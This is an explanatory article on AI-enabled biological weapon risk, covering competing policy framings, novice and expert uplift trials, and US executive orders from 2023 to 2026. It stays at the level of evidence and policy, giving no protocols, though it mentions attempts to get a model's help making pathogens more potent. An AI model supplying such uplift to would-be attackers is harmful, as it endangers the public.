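# How AI-enabled biological threats shape debates over restricting or accelerating AI

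## The threat and the opposite conclusions drawn from it

An AI-enabled biological threat is the danger that an artificial intelligence system helps someone make or use a biological weapon, which is a pathogen or toxin deliberately released to cause disease, death or incapacitation. The concern covers both chatbots that can explain laboratory work and specialised programs that design proteins or DNA. People who agree that the danger is real favour opposite policies. Some want companies or governments to restrict AI. Others want more AI sooner, because systems that might help an attacker also help scientists develop vaccines, detect outbreaks and find treatments.

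In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported five cases of people who concealed what country they were in and sought the model's help in making pathogens or toxins more potent. Kaelber (2026) wrote in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the disclosure intensified the debate over whether to slow AI progress. In September, a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told the Financial Times that information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*.

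Such knowledge is usually called dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an early demonstration from chemistry, in which researchers took an AI model built to discover medicines, set it to look for poisons instead, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Turning such a list into a weapon would still take much more work, and much of the disagreement is about how difficult that work would be.

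### Why biological attacks have been rare

Groups outside government have carried out biological attacks. A religious cult in the United States poisoned people in 1984, and someone sent anthrax through the American mail in 2001. But most such attempts have failed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which grew out of a roundtable of more than 50 experts. An attacker has to know what to do, have the practical skill to do it, obtain materials and equipment, produce enough of the agent, and deliver it. Overcoming one of these barriers does little to help with the next.

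The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make a working biological weapon even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and written protocols to work from, as Sandbrink (2023) describes in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. Part of what the cult lacked was tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and seldom write down. Sandbrink distinguishes manual skill, which a chatbot can do little to provide, from knowledge that an experienced colleague could explain if asked, such as small adjustments, or that comes from combining several specialists' expertise. An AI assistant might well provide this second kind. Laboratory robots could in time reduce the need for manual skill too.

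Organisation and motive matter too. The difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret hampered the Soviet and Iraqi state programmes, on Sandbrink's account. And many violent groups do not want a pandemic. Those that depend on a local population for recruits and money risk losing both through indiscriminate killing, a point that Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) make in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They set the pieces out in a standard formula:

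expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The formula helps explain why two people can describe the same evidence differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot must clear four barriers and has a one-in-ten chance at each. It succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If AI removes the knowledge barrier but leaves the other three unchanged, it succeeds once in 1,000. One observer can truthfully say that the risk has risen tenfold, and another that 999 plots in 1,000 still fail. The calculation also leaves out any change in the number of attempts. Sandbrink notes that if AI makes a laboratory feat look achievable, more people may try it, and that alone raises the chance that somebody succeeds.

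Sources disagree about how many of the barriers AI is lowering. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes tacit knowledge, specialised infrastructure and institutional gatekeeping as all steadily eroding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, is more cautious. It accepts that AI lowers barriers of expertise, but reports that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still hinder novices.

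### Two kinds of tool, and who can hold them

In a 2023 article, Sandbrink distinguished large language models from biological design tools, and most later work has kept the distinction. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gather scattered knowledge, fit it to the user's level, and can raise points the user did not know to ask about. They would affect misuse mainly by giving more people access to existing capabilities. Developers train biological design tools on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. A beginner would struggle to do anything with one of these tools, but a skilled user might be able to make the worst possible attack more harmful.

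The division has since blurred. Developers now add chat interfaces to design software, and AI agents, which carry out many steps and operate other programs on their own, can run the specialist tools for a user. Sandbrink foresaw this combination and considered it the most worrying case because it could both increase the maximum possible harm and give more people the means to cause it. Chan and colleagues report, however, that as of September 2026 no published study had shown AI designing a novel human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory confirmation that it worked.

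A second distinction, independent of the first, is who has access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A company that keeps its model closed runs it on its own computers, so it can monitor what users ask, block some requests and cut off accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. Bengio and colleagues write that this has benefits, because researchers and firms without hundreds of millions of dollars can build on such a model, outsiders can test it for flaws, and a hospital or laboratory can keep sensitive data on its own machines. But open weights also make safeguards much easier to remove, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Most biological design tools are already open-weight.

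### Uplift, for novices and for experts

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the other resources available. A chatbot that gives a correct answer about a pathogen provides no uplift if the user would have found the answer just as easily through a search engine. So the more careful studies give one group an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare their work. Because law, treaty obligations and prudence rule out testing anyone on the real task, researchers substitute harmless procedures that resemble it. Applying the results to weapons therefore requires a further inference. Chan and colleagues read the evidence so far as showing that AI has helped more with work at a computer than with work at a laboratory bench.

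Novice uplift is help for people without laboratory training, while expert uplift is help for people who already have it. In terms of the formula, novice uplift mainly raises the number of attempts to cause already known harms and the share that succeed. Expert uplift can raise severity, because a skilled person may become able to do something worse. Chan and colleagues add that states and other well-resourced groups may gain little in relative terms because they can already do so much. A modest gain could still matter more in their hands than a large one in a beginner's, since they have the staff and laboratories to use it.

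Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsettled whether beginners or insiders deserve more attention, and the answer affects which policies make sense. Identity checks may stop an anonymous beginner, but they do much less to stop an insider at a research institute, who has legitimate credentials and would pass.

### Five arguments from one threat

Five framings of the biological threat recur in the policy debate. Each is used to argue for a course of action and depends on at least one premise that supporters of the other framings can reject.

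The case for **restricting the models** starts from an observation by the writer Holden Karnofsky, cited in *Dark Speculation* (2025), that few people have both the ability to make a biological weapon and the desire to use one. An AI that teaches the skill could give the ability to people who already have the motive. Since only a few companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, the models look like a practical place to intervene. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that qualified outside testers examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for biological and three other dangers, and that government be able to block any that fail. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares this to how regulators treat aircraft. The argument assumes that holding back the models the rule covers keeps the help away from attackers.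 That assumption fails if an equivalent model is free to download, or if lack of knowledge was never what stopped them.

Others would guard the physical supply chain. Whatever a model can explain, an attacker still needs physical material, so they favor DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that sell made-to-order DNA check both the order and the customer before shipping. *In support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, a 2026 open letter from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the evidence on AI's present effect "genuinely mixed" and argues that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". But the case does depend on attackers having to use a supplier that screens, and on screening keeping up with AI-assisted design. People who doubt either will want controls on the models as well.

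Proponents of **speeding up defence** accept that dangerous knowledge will spread and aim to make its use less damaging. Better detection and faster medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and tests) would reduce the harm from natural outbreaks as well as attacks. Bengio and colleagues think using AI for these purposes is likely to be a key part of the answer, especially because current safeguards are so imperfect. Lu and Lewis (2025) argue in *Governance strategies for biological AI* that talk of dual-use leads policymakers to think only about limiting harm, and they want public money for beneficial work that the market neglects, such as new antibiotics. Speeding up defence depends on protection reaching people before an attack does. By Amodei's figures, a drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and a clever design does not shorten that by itself.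 Arguments for accelerating protective technologies are also often taken as arguments for speeding up AI across the board, but the broader case depends on the further claim that general progress helps defenders more than attackers.

Those who want to **win the race against rivals** see AI as a contest between states, which the Federation of American Scientists calls the "Competition Frame". They argue that if a rival will build the same systems anyway, a country that restrains itself gives up its lead and is no safer. This argument assumes that the rival is unwilling to show restraint in return and that national leadership in AI protects against biological attack. The second assumption is less obvious. A lead may deter another government, but it does nothing about a small group with a downloaded model unless the leading country uses its advantage to build defences or set rules that others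 follow.

Finally, some **discount the threat**. They argue that mostly practical barriers stopped earlier attackers, that AI doesn't remove them, and that restrictions hinder science for little gain. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) cites OpenAI's conclusion that its o1 models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the work requires hands-on skills the models could not replace. Quite a few scientists still considered existing measures sufficient in September 2026, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons"). The sceptics' argument depends on these barriers holding as models improve. In 2025 OpenAI began treating newer models as highly capable in this area, which weakens its earlier reassurance, though it did so as a precaution and without what it called "definitive evidence".

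Few people hold only one of these positions. Amodei wants binding tests for AI models and also faster approval of medicines, partly because faster approval may help biodefence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes uplift studies and filters on training data as well as the screening of DNA orders. The positions conflict when one measure blocks something another depends on. A model that refuses questions about viruses may refuse a vaccine researcher, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that excessive secrecy can obstruct public-health preparedness.

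### Three things called restriction

The word "restriction" causes a good deal of confusion, because people use it for three different acts.

Slowing development means a more capable model arrives later or never. Deliberately slowing development of the most capable models, by agreement or by law, is called pacing. It is the broadest of the three approaches, and it delays medical uses along with harmful ones.

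Restricting release lets the developer build the model but limits who can access it. The developer might keep it in-house, offer it only through its own servers, or give it to a few trusted groups first. Amodei's proposal mainly restricts release, since it would let the government stop a finished model from reaching the public.

Restricting use is narrower still. The public can access the model, but it refuses certain requests, filters screen its inputs and outputs, or only verified researchers get its full help with biology. The burden falls mostly on legitimate scientists, whose harmless questions may resemble dangerous ones.

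Someone can consistently support strict limits on how AI is used and oppose any slowdown in its development. But developers who release a model's weights largely give up control over its use, because anyone who has the weights can remove the limits. This is why people argue much more fiercely about open release than about a chatbot's refusals. Some supporters of open release respond that the risk should be judged by the danger a model adds to what existing technology already allows, known as marginal risk.

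Warnings about biological weapons are common in speeches, bills and company documents, but they reveal little about what happened afterwards. For each of the nine disputes between 2023 and December 2026, the useful facts are what someone proposed, what a government or company then adopted, and whether the adopted measure bound AI models. A measure binds models if it requires somebody to test, alter, withhold or delay one. A rule that makes DNA suppliers check their customers may prevent an attack, but it does not bind any AI model. A company's own policy can bind its models, but only while the company follows it.

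## The 2026 uplift trials and how each side reads them

The first well-known tests of uplift were written exercises, and they found little. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Reviewers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three). OpenAI ran a similar study of GPT-4 that year with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. Both groups did slightly better with the model, but the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

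These results are now mainly of historical interest. RAND used models from summer 2023, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and neither study included laboratory work. Two trials published in February 2026 used newer models, and one took place in a laboratory.

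### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with laboratory work. Active Site, an American nonprofit, recruited 153 people from around Boston, about four in five of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques involved. Between late June and late August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Seventy-seven were randomly assigned to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally stop some biological questions.

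Participants attempted five tasks. Three of them, which the researchers called the core, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. Together, these three resemble the way a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find their own methods and pick materials from a stock list that included things they did not need. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

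Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, or 5.2%. Five of the 76 without it did so, or 6.6%. The individual tasks mostly leaned the other way, as the figures in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* show:

| Task | AI plus internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
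| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people finished the core tasks, four of the 77 with AI and five without it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half.

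When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, or about 14 and 31 people. Far fewer did, because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that with so few successes, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

A doubling matters, because expected harm would double too if nothing else changed. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with an effect that would worry a biosecurity official. The trial does rule out a very large effect, at least for these models and these people. If AI had enabled 40% of beginners to finish, around 31 people in that group would have succeeded, but only four did.

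The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 40 of 64 without. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one comparison among many, so it deserves less weight than it would alone. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis designed after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

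Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, even though the cells and equipment were obvious things to photograph and ask about.

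### What experts had predicted

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Those rates would have meant about nine successes in the group without AI and 21 in the group with it.

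Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with median predicted success rates of 30% without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. These subgroups are small and the differences between them are noisy. But virologists mainly overestimated how often beginners would succeed, with or without AI. The ratio between their two medians, 1.33, is close to the 1.32 that the pooled analysis later estimated for the core tasks. They may have underestimated how hard it is to learn lab work alone while having a fair idea of how much a chatbot adds.

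The survey also asked for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, through an attack or a laboratory accident, with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned of the trial's null result and answered again. The median fell to 0.2%, although only 26 people lowered their estimate, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

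Parry and colleagues then asked how a different result would change the estimates. If a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of risk would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the estimated risk, as one would expect from people who see bench skill as one barrier among several. All of these numbers are judgements, and the middle half of the panel's original estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

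### The same generation of models at a computer

In the other February trial, AI made a large difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5.

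One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 benchmark of practical questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI, scored 22.2%. The test was already well known because OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions within their own specialities. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets with an expert score.

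These results come from only 57 people. Ten without a science background answered the question sets over two months, and 47 with science and programming backgrounds worked on the coding problems. Still, the advantage appeared on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology design problem, on which the groups scored about the same. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone received the key published paper at the start, so no one needed AI's help to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that problem, so the result is hard to interpret.

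The gap between the two February trials comes from the tasks, not the models. Both groups of novices had o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, or closely related models. Correctly answering a question about a failed experiment completes the task in one trial but is only an early step in the other. The evidence can therefore look "genuinely mixed", in the words of the open letter on DNA screening, without any two studies contradicting each other.

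Zhang and colleagues also found that, on most sets, the best model working alone beat novices who had models to help them. The novices got less from the models than they could have because they asked poor questions or distrusted good answers. Sceptics can argue that a real attacker would presumably make the same mistakes. The other side can reply that people get better at using tools, and that user skill matters less as AI systems do more of the work alone. In the same trial, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

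An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, falls between the two in subject but is too small to settle anything. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the two groups harder to compare. During preparations, a version of ChatGPT that could take video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. A later model stopped doing this, but users complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

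### Two later trials of written plans

Two further studies with human participants appeared in the second half of 2026, and both again evaluated written plans. Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, published the larger one in July. They recruited 527 non-experts to write attack plans for four kinds of weapon, using either a search engine or an unreleased frontier model. The 139 people in the biological part had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

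The researchers decided in advance to call uplift "material" only if scores rose by at least a tenth of the scale and by more than chance could explain, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. The radiological plans met this standard, with slightly fewer participants, but the biological plans did not. The biological result is more informative than an ordinary null because the same method detected an effect elsewhere with a similar number of participants. In response to the radiological result, Amazon added training data and updated its content filter before releasing the model, and a repeat test found that the altered model no longer met the threshold.

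The other study is much weaker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a written exercise in which ten people used a model called Beam and ten used a rival, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The report concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. But all 20 participants had an AI model, so the exercise compared two models rather than AI with the internet. The low scores show that the task was hard for these people, but they can't show how much either model helped.

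### Would newer models change the result?

Some people took the result of the Active Site trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, which fits the earlier argument in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. This is a reasonable first reading, since models that outscore virologists on written tests did not turn beginners into competent technicians. Others replied that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet.

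Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, examined the participants' chat logs and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces and the right method, which can be done entirely at a computer. In the AI group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task. On those figures, most of the 60 were held back by the bench work rather than by choosing the pieces and method.

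But the notebooks show that many participants requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used an incorrect combination and another four used an unsuitable method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. Many had failed before their manual skill was fairly tested, often after the model gave them bad advice.

This weakens the sceptical reading considerably but does not reverse it. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful in general, so 41% is probably too high an estimate of how everyone else would have done with good advice. The counts also come only from the AI group, so they help explain why its members failed but don't show how a search engine compared. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that advice from 2026 models no longer contains these particular mistakes and that the models handle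 badly written questions better, but nobody has yet measured how many beginners finish the lab work with them.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the beginners learned to grow human cells without AI, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only 12% of the same group produced the harmless virus, so the skills called "foundational" vary widely in difficulty.

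The forecasters who had seen the original results expected little change. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis appeared. If bad advice caused a large share of the failures, the forecasts look low.

Even a strong result in a repeat trial would leave out many of the conditions a real attacker would face. Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials and split the work into separate tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain everything and join the steps together. Participants never had to order DNA, so the trial did not test whether checks on DNA orders work. Other conditions made the work harder than it might be for an attacker. The participants were students paid by the hour who had to stop when the session ended and could not ask anyone for help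 online. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Novices or experts

Another objection is that the trial tested the wrong people. Experts know which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should be able to exploit a better model sooner than beginners can. If that is right, novice uplift is a late warning, because people with some training may have been getting serious help for years before untrained students start completing the whole sequence. Past attacks also give some reason to look at experts. Aum Shinrikyo had a virologist, and American investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

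The counterargument is that novices far outnumber experts. The United States has over 300 million people, of whom roughly 200,000 have doctorates in biology. If the wish to kill on a huge scale is equally rare in both groups, there are about 1,500 times as many would-be attackers without the training as with it. Experts would then be the greater danger only if the expected harm from each expert attacker were more than 1,500 times that from a novice. That is conceivable when a typical novice has almost no chance of success, but it becomes less plausible as AI raises that chance, so greater novice uplift strengthens the case for concentrating on novices. The assumption of equal motive may well be wrong, however, and there is little evidence either way.

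Most of the debate divides people into novices and experts, which leaves out those in between. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than a complete beginner, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field could use AI to work in an unfamiliar one. Specialists in the relevant area would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. In the Active Site trial, prior experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, but all the participants were close to beginners, so there was little variation in experience to test.

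There is little evidence on whether AI helps experts. OpenAI's 2024 study included them and found no significant uplift. Since then, Anthropic has reported that biologists with doctorates did better on written virology exercises with its models than with the internet alone, although reviewers did not consider even the best plans fully workable. An earlier, small Anthropic trial with novices contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. In all of these studies, companies tested their own products using written exercises. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of trained biologists doing physical laboratory work with and without AI.

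Such a trial would be hard to run because experts are harder to find than beginners and differ more from one another. A postdoctoral researcher might have three years of lab experience and a professor twenty. One solution is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the two results. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site study, adds in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and that dual-use work needs closer oversight. He wants pilot studies to start now.

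### Trials that finish after the model is out

Righetti is also concerned about time, because a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. When the results appeared in February 2026, the models tested were no longer the best available. This delay is a problem both for people who want proof of uplift before restricting a model and for people who want to cite the null result as evidence about today's models.

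Benchmarks are quick enough to keep up, but they no longer provide much reassurance. When models scored worse than experts, a company could point to the gap. Models now score better than experts, and a high score doesn't show how much a person could do with a model's help. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines this gap between test results and real-world danger. Some developers have begun to test models without a human user. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation that measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow, using harmless organisms, the model could carry out alone. The novice trials cannot address that question, but a simulation leaves out the physical difficulties that most of Active Site's participants failed to overcome.

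Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, alongside the faster tests. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a leading biology benchmark, so he sees the shortage of people able to run such trials as a bigger obstacle than cost. He argues that companies should build and practise their safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters take months to develop. Under this scheme, a model may be in use for some months before anyone knows how much it helps. In METR's version of the argument, that delay could be tolerable if the developer can still tighten the safeguards when the results come in. The scheme does not work for a model whose release cannot be reversed.

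## US presidential policy from 2023 to 2026

On 25 July 2023, long before anyone had tested uplift in a laboratory, Dario Amodei told a US Senate judiciary subcommittee that AI might soon enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He called this "a grave threat to U.S. national security", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*.

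Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that people can't find in textbooks or through Google, and the researchers examined whether language models could supply it. Amodei (2023) wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* that the models of the time could do so for some steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He described the findings only in outline and offered senators a private briefing. This was a defensible way to handle such material, but nobody outside the briefings could check the central claim.

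Amodei then extrapolated from trends in computing. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Together, these figures imply that effective computing power grows roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. He saw a substantial risk that models would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" within that period unless companies added safeguards. The argument is weak in moving from computing power to biology, because the testimony contains no estimate of how much more a model can explain about laboratory work for each tenfold increase in its training.

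A few days after seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models voluntarily, Amodei proposed that Congress require new models to pass safety tests before release, giving priority to biological and other national security risks. He conceded that this might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that the slowdown might be necessary. But he also argued that if the United States gave up the technology, it would hand its power to adversaries. He reconciled the two positions through export controls, arguing that keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from rivals would give American companies time to undergo strict testing without losing their lead.

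### How the forecast looks now

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. The forecast was fairly good about knowledge, since OpenAI's o3 was outscoring most expert virologists on written questions by 2025, but it looks too early about what people could do with that knowledge. The Active Site trial, at the start of that period, found no clear advantage for beginners with AI, even though it ran without safety classifiers, which is close to the condition Amodei had set.

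The trial doesn't settle the matter, because Amodei was talking about a wider range of attackers than complete beginners. Companies also added safeguards, so the absence of an attack would not refute a forecast of what would happen without them. But Amodei himself seems to have pushed the date back. In June 2026, three years after his testimony and after Anthropic released its Mythos model, he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

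### What Biden's order required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023, three months after the hearing. Its central definition is of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The first example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

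Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how the companies protected those weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on testing, the reports had to include the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop or use biological weapons. Biden did not need a new law from Congress because he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence.

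These provisions were reporting requirements more than testing requirements, though the law firm Linklaters has described them as both. The order set no standard that models had to pass and gave officials no power to block their release. Before NIST's guidance existed, a company that had run no biological tests had no results to report. Amodei had asked for considerably stronger requirements.

The order also had to set out which models it covered before anyone knew what they could do, so it used the amount of computation in training. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it was 10²³, one-thousandth as many. The order does not explain the difference. The likely reason is that biological design tools are much smaller than chatbots, so a single threshold high enough to exclude ordinary chatbots would also have excluded all of those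 tools. Models such as EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, a protein model released in 2024 and trained with about 10²⁴ operations, exceeded the lower threshold. No known chatbot had reached the general threshold when Biden signed the order.

Computation is easy to count but only a rough guide to danger. A harmless protein model could exceed the biological threshold, and a smaller model trained on carefully chosen virus data could stay below it. The threshold also becomes less effective over time. If algorithms become twice as efficient each year, as Amodei estimated, matching a given model's ability takes only an eighth as much computation after three years. The order allowed the Commerce Department to update the figures, but the department did not keep up.

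Other parts of the order dealt with biology more directly. The Department of Homeland Security had to assess how AI could assist with these weapons and recommend ways to regulate the models. The Defense Department had to commission a National Academies of Sciences study on how AI could both increase and reduce biological risk. The order also required agencies that fund life-science research to make DNA synthesis screening a condition of their grants, on the grounds that AI could substantially increase the misuse of synthetic DNA. Biden used the same threat to justify oversight of both AI models and the synthetic DNA supply chain.

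### What the repeal removed

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting requirement, including its lower threshold for biological models. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it.

The repeal ended officials' right under the order to learn that a company was training a large biological model, or that its tests had found signs of danger. It did not free any model that the government had been holding back, since the order gave no power to stop a release. The loss of information matters most for the companies least inclined to volunteer it.

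Some of Biden's work survived because it did not depend on the reporting duty. His administration had set up a government institute to test models before release, with the companies' agreement. Trump's administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI still has voluntary agreements with major developers to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

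### Biosecurity inside a plan for faster AI

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". It aimed mainly to speed up American AI development by removing regulations, building data centres and encouraging the use of American models, including open-weight ones. But it also acknowledged that AI could give malicious people new ways to make dangerous pathogens, and included a short list of biosecurity measures.

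Most of the biosecurity measures in the 2025 AI Action Plan concerned DNA orders. The plan called for institutions with federal research funding to use only suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government would enforce this requirement rather than rely on suppliers' assurances. The plan also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers. Executive Order 14292 had already ordered a revision of the screening rules in May 2025, and a new federal screening policy followed in November 2026. The plan also assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to work with developers to evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks, including biological weapons.

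Taking the threat seriously is compatible with wanting faster AI, provided that the dangerous step can be blocked somewhere else. The plan relied mostly on screening DNA sales. If that screening fails, the main federal check left on the models is a set of evaluations that companies can decline.

### The 2026 order on frontier models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the government a larger role in examining frontier models before release, a notable change for an administration that had repealed Biden's order as overreach. But the examination is voluntary and concerns hacking.

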